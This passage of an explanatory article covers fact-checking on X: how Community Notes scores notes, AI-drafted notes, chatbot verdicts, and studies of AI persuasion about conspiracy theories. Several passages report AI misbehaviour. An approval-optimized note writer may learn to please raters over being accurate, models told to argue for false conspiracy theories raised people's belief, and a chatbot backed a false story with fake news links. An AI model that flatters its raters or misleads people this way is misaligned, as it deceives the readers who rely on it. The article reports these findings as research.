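|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.25 | No |
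| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the top row, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the one on the right. The raters' viewpoints explain every rating, so the note term is zero, even though nine in ten raters found the note helpful.

The real software also pulls every note term towards zero, and the pull has more effect on notes with few ratings. With an invented penalty, if one rater from each side fully approves a note, its term might be 0.25. If five from each side do, it might be 0.42.

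Agreement between people with opposing loyalties is evidence of accuracy, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. But they can still share a mistake, and if notes are shown only when both sides agree, an accurate note that one side resents will stay hidden.

### How well Community Notes works

The notes that X does display seem to be reliable, at least on one medical topic. A 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). That figure doesn't cover misleading posts that never get a note.

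The notes' coverage is much weaker. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post was true. Of the 29,294 posts in the main sample, 15.6% received any note and 3.3% had one on display. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, which typically replied in about a minute.

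X also displays only notes that call a post misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the sample were accurate. Community Notes therefore doesn't help readers who doubt an accurate post. Yet of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51% true.

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, but people's ratings still determine which ones it displays. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that their AI writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed. The AI writer selects posts where a note is likely to succeed, and two versions of Grok then research each post and draft notes. Other models check the sources and reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. The software deletes submitted notes if their early ratings are poor.

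That design optimizes for raters' approval, much as YouTube optimized for watch time. Approval across political lines is a better proxy for accuracy than watch time, but a system trained to win approval may learn to please raters as well as to be accurate.

Li and Bakker ran a separate AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either extreme, especially on the right. X still displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI writer could start only after users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings.

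Raters found the AI notes more acceptable than the human ones and praised their sources and neutral language, but there is little sign that the AI notes were more accurate. When raters found fault, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23% on posts that had both). They were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because it corrected a joke.

### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

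A chatbot can give a verdict on any post without waiting for raters. Whether that helps depends on how often the verdict is right and how readers use it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested both with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw neither.

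ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It was right about three of the true headlines, wrong about four and unsure about thirteen. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points.

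That model is now very old. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks that X users made in English to two bots built on newer models, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies.

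The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate some of the posts. In a September 2026 version of the study, cited by Wack and Warren, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 59.3%. By this measure the model was nearly as good as another professional, but the measure is weak because the professionals had no standard for reliably reaching the same answer.

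Verdicts also differ between bots. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Newer models may do better, but fact-checkers often disagree with each other, so comparing the models with them will not show clearly how much better.

Giving a model better evidence appears to help more than letting it search freely. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked, and concludes that a curated database of evidence was the most promising aid. The curated evidence was PolitiFact's own summaries, so a model that read a summary and reached PolitiFact's verdict was checking the claim against a standard set by PolitiFact's journalists.

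When nobody has yet fact-checked a claim, a chatbot may rely on whatever it finds. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a chatbot supporting a false story involving Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, with links to fake news articles. After Full Fact published a correction about AI-generated images of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the correction to answer correctly. Two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer.

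### Persuasion works in both directions

Conversation can change beliefs more than a label can. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to respond to each person's reasons for believing it. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

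The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses covered 2,044 people, and the estimated effect was still about 20%. The effect does not seem to depend on deference to a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found it even when people thought they were talking to a human.

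In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether these conversations worked because the AI was right. They told models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in three of the experiments.

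| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was on average about as persuasive when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. The instruction reduced the model's ability to mislead people by roughly two-thirds but barely affected its ability to correct them. The model must therefore have had some information about which claims were true, and used it when told to. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

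Under the accuracy instruction, only about 6% of the model's checkable claims for the theories were clearly false, yet people's belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. This suggests that checking one sentence at a time is not enough to secure truth. A selection of accurate facts can support a false conclusion, and judging whether the selection is fair is harder than judging whether each fact is correct.

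### Who should set the standard?

If companies can instruct and train models to be more truthful, somebody has to decide what counts as truthful. In *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued that society could hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. They suggested a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Such a rule avoids having to prove that a machine lied, which would require knowing what it believed. Under their proposal, institutions would evaluate systems before and after release.

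Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. The danger is greater than with a newspaper, because a ruling about one popular model can change the answers that millions of people receive. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. Supporters could say the order protects accuracy, while critics could say it lets a government define accuracy to fit its politics.

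One reply is to keep the standard narrow. A system can avoid negligent falsehoods by admitting uncertainty, so evaluators could enforce the standard only where the evidence is strong. But a captured evaluator would also decide where the evidence is strong. Hedging can also mislead people, since readers became more inclined to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them.

Another option is to have several competing judges, so that no single one controls the answer. Users of X already have something like this in Grok and Perplexity. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. When participants knew that Grok had written a fact-check, their responses also split along party lines. Competition may therefore leave each party with a fact-checker that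 the other ignores.

Community Notes offers a way round this by requiring agreement between the sides, and Meta chose a similar system when it ended its American fact-checking programme. Users decide which notes appear, but X decides how much agreement is enough and which kinds of note are eligible. For example, X stopped notes from confirming accurate posts. When the two sides disagree about the facts, the system usually displays no note.

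Professional fact-checkers could set the standard instead, but *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) describes a growing crisis of legitimacy in their field. Whoever sets the standard, outsiders can guard against abuse only if they can examine the evidence behind each verdict. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof. But Wack and Warren found that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so its readers often have no cited evidence to examine.
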